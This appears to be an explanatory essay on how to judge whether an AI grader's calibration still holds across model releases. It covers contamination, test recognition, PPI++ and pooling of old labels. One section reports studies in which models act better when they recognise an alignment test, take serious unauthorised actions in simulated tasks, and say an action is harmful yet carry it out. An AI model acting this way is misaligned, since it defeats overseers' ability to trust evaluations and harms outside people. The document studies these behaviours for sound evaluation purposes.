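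Scores on a coding test can rise quickly even when the test is flawed. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of frontier models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the audit described earlier, its engineers judged 249 of those tasks broken, which leaves 482. A model that passes 80.3% of the 731 tasks passes about 587, so at least 105 of its passes, or 18%, must be on tasks judged broken.

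Some of these passing patches may still be good code, since some tasks are broken because their tests reject many correct solutions. But for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The rise could come from better programming, from memorised solutions or from habits that happen to satisfy this kind of test. If training had raised only the score, maintainers would accept a smaller share of a new model's passing patches than of an old model's.

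### Test questions in the training data

A model that has seen a test's questions and answers during training can score well without being able to solve similar problems. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured this effect by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either 15,000 clean examples or about 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six complete benchmarks. Average accuracy on those benchmarks was 42.5% with the clean data and 53.3% with the contaminated data. Accuracy rose from 21.7% to 40% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition but stayed at 77.5% on another, AMC 2023, so contamination can affect some tests much more than others.

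Whether contamination changes the relation depends on which outcome is used. An expert who checks a memorised answer will call it correct, so the relation between the test score and the expert's verdict on that answer stays the same. The relation changes only if the outcome measures what the model can do elsewhere, for example on a reworded version of the question.

Suppose release A answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. It can solve reworded versions of 90% of the questions it got right and 10% of those it got wrong. Release B is no more capable, but it has memorised 20 of the questions that release A got wrong. It answers 70 correctly and can solve reworded versions of 47 of those, or 67%. For the questions it gets wrong, the share is still 10%. With S = 1 for a correct answer, c is zero and d is −0.23. Release B scores 20 percentage points higher, but each release can solve 50 of the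 100 reworded questions.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared original and reworded questions across public models. The ordinary leaderboard ranking had a correlation of 0.997 with a ranking corrected for contamination. The study could confirm unusual contamination in only 3 of 188 model-benchmark combinations. If contamination raises the scores of both releases equally, it causes no break between them, but both scores overstate what the models can do. A correlation across many models of very different ability is weak evidence about how two nearly equal successive releases rank, because a few memorised questions could decide which one scores higher.

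More recent evidence is less reassuring. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. After answering one test question, some of them wrote out the next questions in order, with the correct answers and a spelling mistake from the original. The study also calculates a stricter score, which marks a question as wrong if the study detected that it had leaked. This score may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those questions anyway.

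The effect probably depends on when the model sees the test and how often. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added copies of the MATH benchmark's test questions to pretraining data and found that scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. In the Qwen fine-tuning experiment, three copies raised scores a lot. A few copies late in training may raise scores more than the same number mixed into a huge pretraining set, though the two experiments used different models and tests.

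Fresh questions avoid the problem until they leak too. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) generate new questions from recent scientific papers every six months and use them for a single evaluation. Models have to put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps or choose the next passage. For each pair of public and private tests in the same field, they divide the difference between a model's two scores by their average. Scores of 80% and 60% give 20/70, or 0.29. A harder private test would produce the same gap, so an evaluator should look at how the gap changes between releases.

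### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use because it recognises the test. As with memorised answers, the team can't detect this by comparing scores with expert labels on the same test outputs. If the model behaves well throughout the test, the scores and labels will both correctly show good behaviour. The team needs an outcome from outside the test, such as behaviour in monitored real use.

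Suppose a team can observe a model in 100 situations, each both as a test and in real use. S is 1 if the model misbehaves in the test, and Y is 1 if it misbehaves in real use. Release A misbehaves in the same 40 situations both times. Release B has the same tendencies but recognises half of the tests and behaves well in those, so it misbehaves in only 20 tests but still in 40 real situations. Misbehaviour in a test is still always matched by misbehaviour in real use, but 20 of the 80 situations with a clean test result now also lead to real misbehaviour, compared with none for release A. As a result, c is +0.25 and d is −0.25.

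*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested eight recent models on 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks and measured how often each took serious unauthorised action against people or systems outside the task. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But later Anthropic models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the fall came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

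Recognition is also difficult to measure. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted that answer, or the model may have suspected a test during the run without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Comparing only the runs in which neither release mentions a test therefore doesn't fully solve the problem.

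Recognition can also bias a test in the opposite direction. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may take actions it would avoid in real use, so the test would overstate the danger. The signs of c and d therefore depend on what the model thinks the test is.

Järviniemi and colleagues also compared what models said with what they did. In simulated replays of a real incident, they gave Mythos 5 more and more information showing that the person affected was real and had nothing to do with the evaluation. When questioned directly, the model increasingly recognised that its planned action would cause harm, but its behaviour during the task didn't improve. Six of the seven models in this comparison often showed a similar mismatch. A score based on a model's stated judgement is easy to collect, but in this setting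 it predicted the model's actions poorly, and more poorly for some models than for others.

A team can look for test recognition directly by running each scenario in versions that look more and less like a test, then checking whether the difference in behaviour varies by release, as *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* did. A larger difference in the new release would suggest that its test results have become less representative of real use, although the model may recognise even the less obvious version as a test.

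### Three Llama releases compared with human data

Sometimes the relation seems to change and none of these explanations clearly applies. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, the newest of three Llama releases, all with 70 billion parameters, matched human data less well than its predecessors. The study didn't use a judge model for its main results, so a replaced judge can't explain the difference. Each release read a real person's answers to one questionnaire and then completed a second questionnaire as that person. For every pair of questionnaires, the study calculated the correlation between them across 40 simulated people and compared it with the outcome, the correlation in a panel of 2,058 real people.

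| | Correlation with the human results | Pairs with the right sign | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.68 | 13 of 14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.70 | 13 of 14 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.65 | 10 of 14 | 0.40 |

Agreement improved slightly from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and then fell, but the small panel leaves wide margins of error. The 14 pairs share respondents and questionnaires, so they contain less information than 14 independent pairs would. Even with independent pairs, a correlation of 0.65 would have a 95% interval from about 0.18 to 0.88. The smallest possible p-value for the difference in correct signs between Llama 3.3 and the older release is 0.25. This would require Llama 3.3 to have missed three pairs that the older release got right, and to have got none right that the older release missed.

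Results on this panel can differ from those on a larger set. Qwen 3.8 got the sign right for 71% of the panel's 14 pairs but 83% of the 139 pairs in a larger grid. Sampling settings also affect results. In a separate check on six pairs, raising Llama 3.1's temperature by 0.2 increased its average error from 0.25 to 0.33, an increase about as large as the difference in error between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3.

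If Llama 3.3's true rate of correct signs were as low as it appeared, about 46 independent pairs per release would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The study ran Llama 3.1 on all 139 pairs but the other two releases only on the 14. Running those two on all 139 pairs would probably show whether the fall is real, but it wouldn't explain the cause.

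## Checking an old calibration and deciding whether to pool

Suppose a team has fitted a calibration to 200 labelled answers from older releases, and the developer then releases a new model. The grader can rate thousands of the new model's answers in a day, but the experts have time to label only 100 of them. The team needs to know whether the old calibration still predicts outcomes correctly and, if it doesn't, how much weight to give the old labels.

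### The mean-residual test

Landesberg and Narayan's check of the average residual has four steps:

1. Fit the calibration, f, to the old labels and then leave it unchanged.
2. Have experts label a random sample of the new release's answers. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels.
3. Subtract each answer's predicted outcome from its actual outcome to get the residual, Y − f(S).
4. Divide the mean residual by its standard error and test whether it differs from zero. With several releases, correct for the number of tests.

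Suppose experts rate severity from 0 to 1, and the 100 new labels give a mean residual of −0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error is 0.25/√100 = 0.025, so z = −2.4 and the p-value is about 0.02. The new answers are less severe, on average, than the old rule predicts.

This is good evidence that the fitted rule is wrong for the new release, but weaker evidence that the relation changed, because the rule may already have been slightly wrong for the old releases. If the 200 old labels had the same scatter, the rule's average prediction has a standard error of 0.25/√200, or 0.018. The combined standard error is √(0.025² + 0.018²) = 0.031, which gives z = −1.96 and a p-value of 0.05. The evidence weakens further if the new scores are far from the old ones. For a straight-line calibration, a difference of one standard deviation between the average scores doubles the calibration's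 contribution to the variance and raises the p-value to 0.09.

For more flexible calibrations, Landesberg and Narayan measure this extra uncertainty by refitting the rule on different subsets of the old labels. When they estimated average outcomes, 95% intervals computed by leaving out one batch of labels at a time covered the true value only 70% to 89% of the time. Intervals from a bootstrap that refitted the rule in every resample, combined with a bias correction, covered it about 95% of the time.

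A sample of 50 to 200 labels can reliably detect only fairly large shifts. Even if we ignore error in the old calibration, a test with a residual standard deviation of 0.25 has 80% power to detect a shift of 0.10 with 50 labels or 0.05 with 200 labels. For yes-or-no outcomes, where the standard deviation is often near 0.45, the shifts must be about 0.18 and 0.09 for the same power.

### What the experiments show

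In Landesberg and Narayan's Chatbot Arena experiment, the calibration came from Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt. The three systems that passed were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with an unusual system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The deliberately unhelpful system failed, with a mean residual of −0.31.

A shift that large is easy to detect. If the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.25, ten labels would usually be enough. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the small changes that successive releases are more likely to produce. GPT-5 supplied the outcomes, and GPT-4.1 nano was the cheaper judge. The two models have the same developer and received identical instructions, so they may share mistakes that human experts would notice, which would make the test easier to pass.

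A smaller experiment on programming problems avoids this weakness because unit tests supplied the outcomes. Landesberg and Narayan fitted the calibration to GPT-4o's answers, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The calibration passed the check for two versions of GPT-4o with different prompts but failed for GPT-4o mini, with a mean residual of −0.065 (p = 0.006). They attribute the failure to the model judging its own answers.

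The pass rates suggest a simpler explanation. GPT-4o solved 87.4% of the problems and GPT-4o mini 80.9%, a difference of exactly 0.065. So on average, the calibration predicted GPT-4o's pass rate for GPT-4o mini, as it would if the scores contained almost no information. The paper reports a J of only 0.05 for the judge on code correctness. The two versions that passed the calibration check had pass rates within 0.2 percentage points of the original, so a rule that ignored the scores would probably have passed too. A team should therefore also check that the score predicts the outcome within the new release.

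### Errors that cancel

A calibration can also pass because errors at different scores cancel. Suppose half of the new answers score one standard deviation below average, with a mean residual of +0.1, and the other half score one above, with a mean residual of −0.1. The overall mean residual is zero, so a test of the mean residual would not reliably detect the problem, however many labels were collected.

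Regressing the residuals on the score does detect it. The slope of this regression is −0.1 per standard deviation of score, and its standard error is about 0.031 after allowing for error in the old calibration slope, so z is about −3.3. If the calibration is a straight line, this is the same as testing whether its slope changed between the old and new labels.

The cancelling errors matter for two reasons. The old rule overestimates the severity of high-scoring answers, which are the ones a team is most likely to send to reviewers. The rule will also stop being right on average when the mix of scores changes. If 80% of the answers in the next test score high, the mean residual will be 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.06.

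Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge this limitation and suggest checking the residuals separately in each tenth of the score distribution. With 100 labels, however, each tenth contains only ten answers. Its mean residual has a standard error of 0.08, so the check would usually miss an error of 0.1. A regression, or a comparison of two or three wide bands, makes better use of a small sample.

The Gemma judge update produced the same kind of cancellation by lowering scores for weak proposals and raising them for strong ones. Zhang and Yang found that a single formula for converting old scores to new ones can correct the average but removes less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

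### Estimating the average without deciding whether to pool

A team that needs only the new release's average outcome doesn't have to decide whether the relation changed. It can average the old rule's predictions over all the graded answers and add the mean residual from the labelled ones. If the average prediction is 0.30 and the mean residual is −0.06, the estimate is 0.24.

If the answers to label are chosen at random, this estimate is unbiased even if the old rule is badly wrong, because the residuals measure the rule's average error on the new release. The estimate's standard error is about 0.025 if thousands of answers have scores. Error in the old calibration doesn't increase the standard error, because the residuals correct for it too.

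Without the correction, a change in the base rate alone can cause a large error. In another experiment, Landesberg and Narayan varied the share of positives in the calibration data from 30% to 70%, while 51% of the test cases were positive. The bias in the estimated average ranged from −0.14 to +0.14.

This approach is called *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI. When a grader's scores are poor predictions, adding them at full strength can make the estimate noisier than the labels alone. PPI++ therefore multiplies them by a weight λ. For m labelled and n unlabelled answers, Chen and colleagues write the estimate as

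average label + λ × (average score of unlabelled answers − average score of labelled answers).

If the labelled sample happens to contain too many high-scoring answers, the second term lowers the estimate. For a yes-or-no flag, the variance is smallest at

λ = [n/(n + m)] × Cov(S, Y)/Var(S),

which is the slope of the outcome on the score, slightly reduced because the unlabelled sample is finite.

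For the earlier grader, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the best λ is 0.58 when the base rate is 30% and there are 100 labelled answers and 1,900 unlabelled ones. If 30% of the labelled answers are harmful, and the grader flags 45% of the labelled answers but only 41% of the unlabelled ones, the estimate is 0.30 + 0.58 × (0.41 − 0.45), or about 28%. The standard error is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for λ = 1 and 4.6 for the labels alone. With the scores, 100 labels give about the same precision as 168 labels without them. If the grader is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the average label.

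The team can also work out how many answers to label. According to Landesberg and Narayan, the best ratio of labels to scores is proportional to the square root of the ratio of a score's cost to a label's cost. In their example, a label cost about 16 times as much as a score, and the best share of answers to label was 17%. If human labels cost 400 times as much as scores and nothing else changed, the best share would be about 3%.

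PPI++ generally needs labels from every model in a comparison, as Fiedler points out. It also estimates only the average, so a team that wants to predict outcomes for individual answers still has to choose a calibration.

### Keeping, moving or replacing the old calibration

The team could fit one line to all 300 labels, which is full pooling. It could keep the old slope and move the line by the mean residual, which gives the new release its own intercept. Or it could estimate both the intercept and the slope from the 100 new labels alone.

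Refitting both the slope and the intercept makes predictions less precise than refitting only the intercept, especially at extreme scores. At two standard deviations above the average score, the prediction's standard error is 0.056 if both are refitted and 0.043 if the old slope is kept. But if the true slope changed by 0.1 per standard deviation, keeping the old slope would cause an error of 0.2 at that score.

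Even a few new labels can be more useful than a calibration from a different setting. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studied judges across subject areas and measured their predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the score started at 0.232. A logistic calibration from another subject raised it by 0.052 on average, while one fitted to 16 labels from the right subject lowered it by 0.052. This comparison covers only one judge, and successive releases are probably more alike than different subjects, so a refit on 16 new labels may not beat the old calibration.

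*Partial pooling* moves the old line part of the way towards the new labels. Let r be the observed mean residual, −0.06, and β the old rule's true average error on the new release. The team corrects the line by w × r and has to choose w. The error in this correction is

w × r − β = w(r − β) − (1 − w)β.

The sampling error r − β has variance σ_B² = 0.025². β varies too, partly because the calibration has an error of its own with standard deviation σ_A = 0.018, and partly because the relation may change at each update. If these changes average zero and have standard deviation τ, β has variance V = τ² + σ_A². The expected squared error is therefore w²σ_B² + (1 − w)²V, which is smallest at

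w = V/(V + σ_B²).

With τ = 0.03, w is 0.66, so the team should lower the line by about 0.04. If τ is zero, w is one third, the share of labels that are new, and this is full pooling. If τ is very large, w is close to 1 and the release gets its own intercept.

This is a simple case of the hierarchical model in Röver's (2024) lecture slides, *Historical control data*. Each estimate varies around its own true value, and the true values vary around a common mean with standard deviation τ. The same formula applies to the slope.

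A team can estimate τ from earlier updates. Suppose it ran the same check at five of them, with 200 old labels and 100 new ones each time, and the mean residuals were +0.05, −0.06, +0.04, −0.03 and +0.02. Their average square is 0.0018. Subtracting the variance due to sampling and calibration error, 0.0009, leaves 0.0009, so τ is about 0.03. But with only five updates, any τ from zero to about 0.10 would fit these data, and w could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.94. A team with only one or two earlier updates has to rely mainly on judgement for τ and should report results for several values.

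The possibility of change also limits how much information old labels can contribute. Here the 200 old labels contribute as much as about 52 new ones, and an unlimited number would contribute only as much as 0.25²/0.03², or about 69. *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* gives this limit for medical data, as the variance within trials divided by the variance between them. In one of its examples, 14 patients from an earlier trial contributed only as much information as 7 in a new one.

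### Why a passed test is a poor reason to pool

One option is to pool the labels when a test finds no significant change and keep them separate when it does. Medical statisticians call this *test-then-pool* and use it to decide whether to add untreated or standard-treatment patients from an old trial to the control group of a new one.

Viele, Berry and colleagues (2014), in *Use of historical control data for assessing treatment effects in clinical trials*, consider an old trial in which 65 of 100 control patients responded and a new one with 200 control patients. If researchers first test at the 10% level whether the two response rates differ, they pool when between 109 and 149 of the new control patients respond. With 108 responses instead of 109, they exclude all 100 old patients. If the true response rate has risen to 75%, they will still pool at least 40% of the time. Pooling then lowers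 the control group's estimated response rate, which makes an ineffective new treatment look better than it is.

The problem is similar for model releases. Suppose the true shift is −0.06, and the team has 200 old labels and 100 new ones with a standard deviation of 0.25. The test misses this shift half the time. When it does, the pooled line reflects only a third of the shift on average, because only a third of the labels are new. The nominal 95% interval for the line's level at the average score then contains the true value only 21% of the time. The interval is too narrow because it is calculated as if all 300 labels came from one relation.

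When the test does detect the shift, the estimates are biased the other way. Samples that happen to exaggerate the shift are more likely to give a significant result, so the significant estimates average −0.076, when the true value is −0.06. The two biases partly offset each other, but the overall average is still −0.048, and the intervals contain the true value only 58% of the time.

The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the line's level under four approaches. The last column uses the old slope with a new intercept.

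| True shift | Always pool | Pool after a passed test | Partial pooling, τ = 0.03 | New intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 0.06 | 0.043 | 0.035 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| 0.10 | 0.068 | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.025 |

Pooling is better than fitting a new intercept only if the true shift is smaller than about 0.03. The test doesn't reach 80% power until the shift is about 0.09, so it often misses shifts that are large enough for pooling to do harm. Partial pooling does better than test-then-pool for moderate shifts, but with τ fixed at 0.03 it does worse when the shift is 0.10. A full hierarchical model re-estimates τ, so it gives the old data less weight when the new labels are inconsistent with them.

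Viele and colleagues argue that the decision to use old data should depend on how likely large changes are. A rule against any inflation of false positives would forbid using old data at all, because it can always mislead if the true rate has changed enough. In their example, always pooling improves both power and the false-positive rate if the true control rate is between about 61% and 67%. But if it is 80%, the false-positive rate approaches 20% instead of 2.5%. Test-then-pool limits this damage because it usually detects very large differences. They also mention replacing the preliminary test with an equivalence test.

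### Closed testing

Doctors face a similar choice when they apply a risk model developed on one group of patients to another. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, use a fixed sequence of tests to decide how much of a logistic model to re-estimate. If the model has p coefficients besides the intercept, each test compares a complete refit with a simpler option:

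| Simpler option | Degrees of freedom | If the refit is not significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| Old model unchanged | p + 1 | Keep the old model |
| New intercept | p | Change only the intercept |
| New intercept, and all old coefficients multiplied by one factor | p − 1 | Make these two changes |

The procedure stops at the first non-significant result and leads to the complete refit if all three tests are significant. Any change requires a significant first test, so the chance of altering a correct model stays near 5%, though in simulations it was 7% or 8% in the smallest samples.

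If the score is the only variable, p = 1 and the last row is a complete refit, so the team needs only the first two tests. It first tests the intercept and slope together, then tests the slope with the intercept free to change. With a score and seven topic markers, p = 8 and all three tests apply.

In one of Vergouwe and colleagues' examples, a model predicted which prostate cancers were indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. The model came from a group of patients with 20% indolent cancers, and the researchers applied it to 278 men from a screening programme, where the figure was 49%. The old model clearly didn't fit the new group (chi-square of 326 on 8 degrees of freedom), but refitting the whole model was not significantly better than changing only the intercept (7.3 on 7, p = 0.40), so the procedure changed only the intercept. The complete refit overfitted, so its predictions would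 have been too extreme for new patients.

In the simulations, closed testing also gave more accurate coefficients than refitting, but the old model was already correct there, which favours any method that tends to keep it. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that closed testing and routine refitting never did better than simply recalibrating the old model, and often needed much more data. For a team with 100 labels, a new intercept or partial pooling is probably a better default.

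Closed testing has the same problem with intervals as test-then-pool, because it uses the same data to choose the model and to estimate it. It also treats the old coefficients as exact. Vergouwe and colleagues designed it mainly for researchers who have a published formula but not the data behind it. A team that has kept its old labelled answers should use the interaction regression, which allows for error in both sets of coefficients.

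### A procedure for each new release

1. **Set the tolerable change.** Before looking at the outcomes, write down how large an error in the average would alter a decision, and how large an error at any important score, such as the threshold for human review.
2. **Check the grader.** *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of items with known labels and rerunning it whenever the provider, model version or settings change. If agreement falls materially, stop or go back to the old version before judging the new release.
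3. **Collect the new labels.** Choose answers at random, or at random within each score band with recorded fractions, and hide the release from the experts. To show with 80% power that the old rule's average error is within 0.05 when it is really zero, the team needs about 215 independent labels if the residual standard deviation is 0.25.
4. **Measure the old calibration before changing it.** Guidelines for medical prediction models, as *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* explains, require this too. Calculate the mean residual and the slope of the residuals on the score, with intervals that allow for repeated prompts. If more than about 5% of the new scores fall outside the range of the old labels, collect labels there before making predictions for those answers.
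5. **Compare the intervals with the tolerable change.** If the 90% intervals for the errors in the average and at every important score lie within their limits, keep the old calibration. If only the level is clearly wrong, change the intercept, and if the slope is clearly wrong too, refit both. If the results are inconclusive, collect more labels or use partial pooling with several values of τ.
6. **Estimate the average outcome with the new labels.** Use PPI++ or add the mean residual, even if the old calibration passed.
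7. **Report the decision and the evidence for it.** Give the tolerable change, the number and source of the old and new labels, the mean residual and residual slope with their intervals, and the calibration used. If old labels contributed to the new calibration, state how much weight they received and how the result changes without them.
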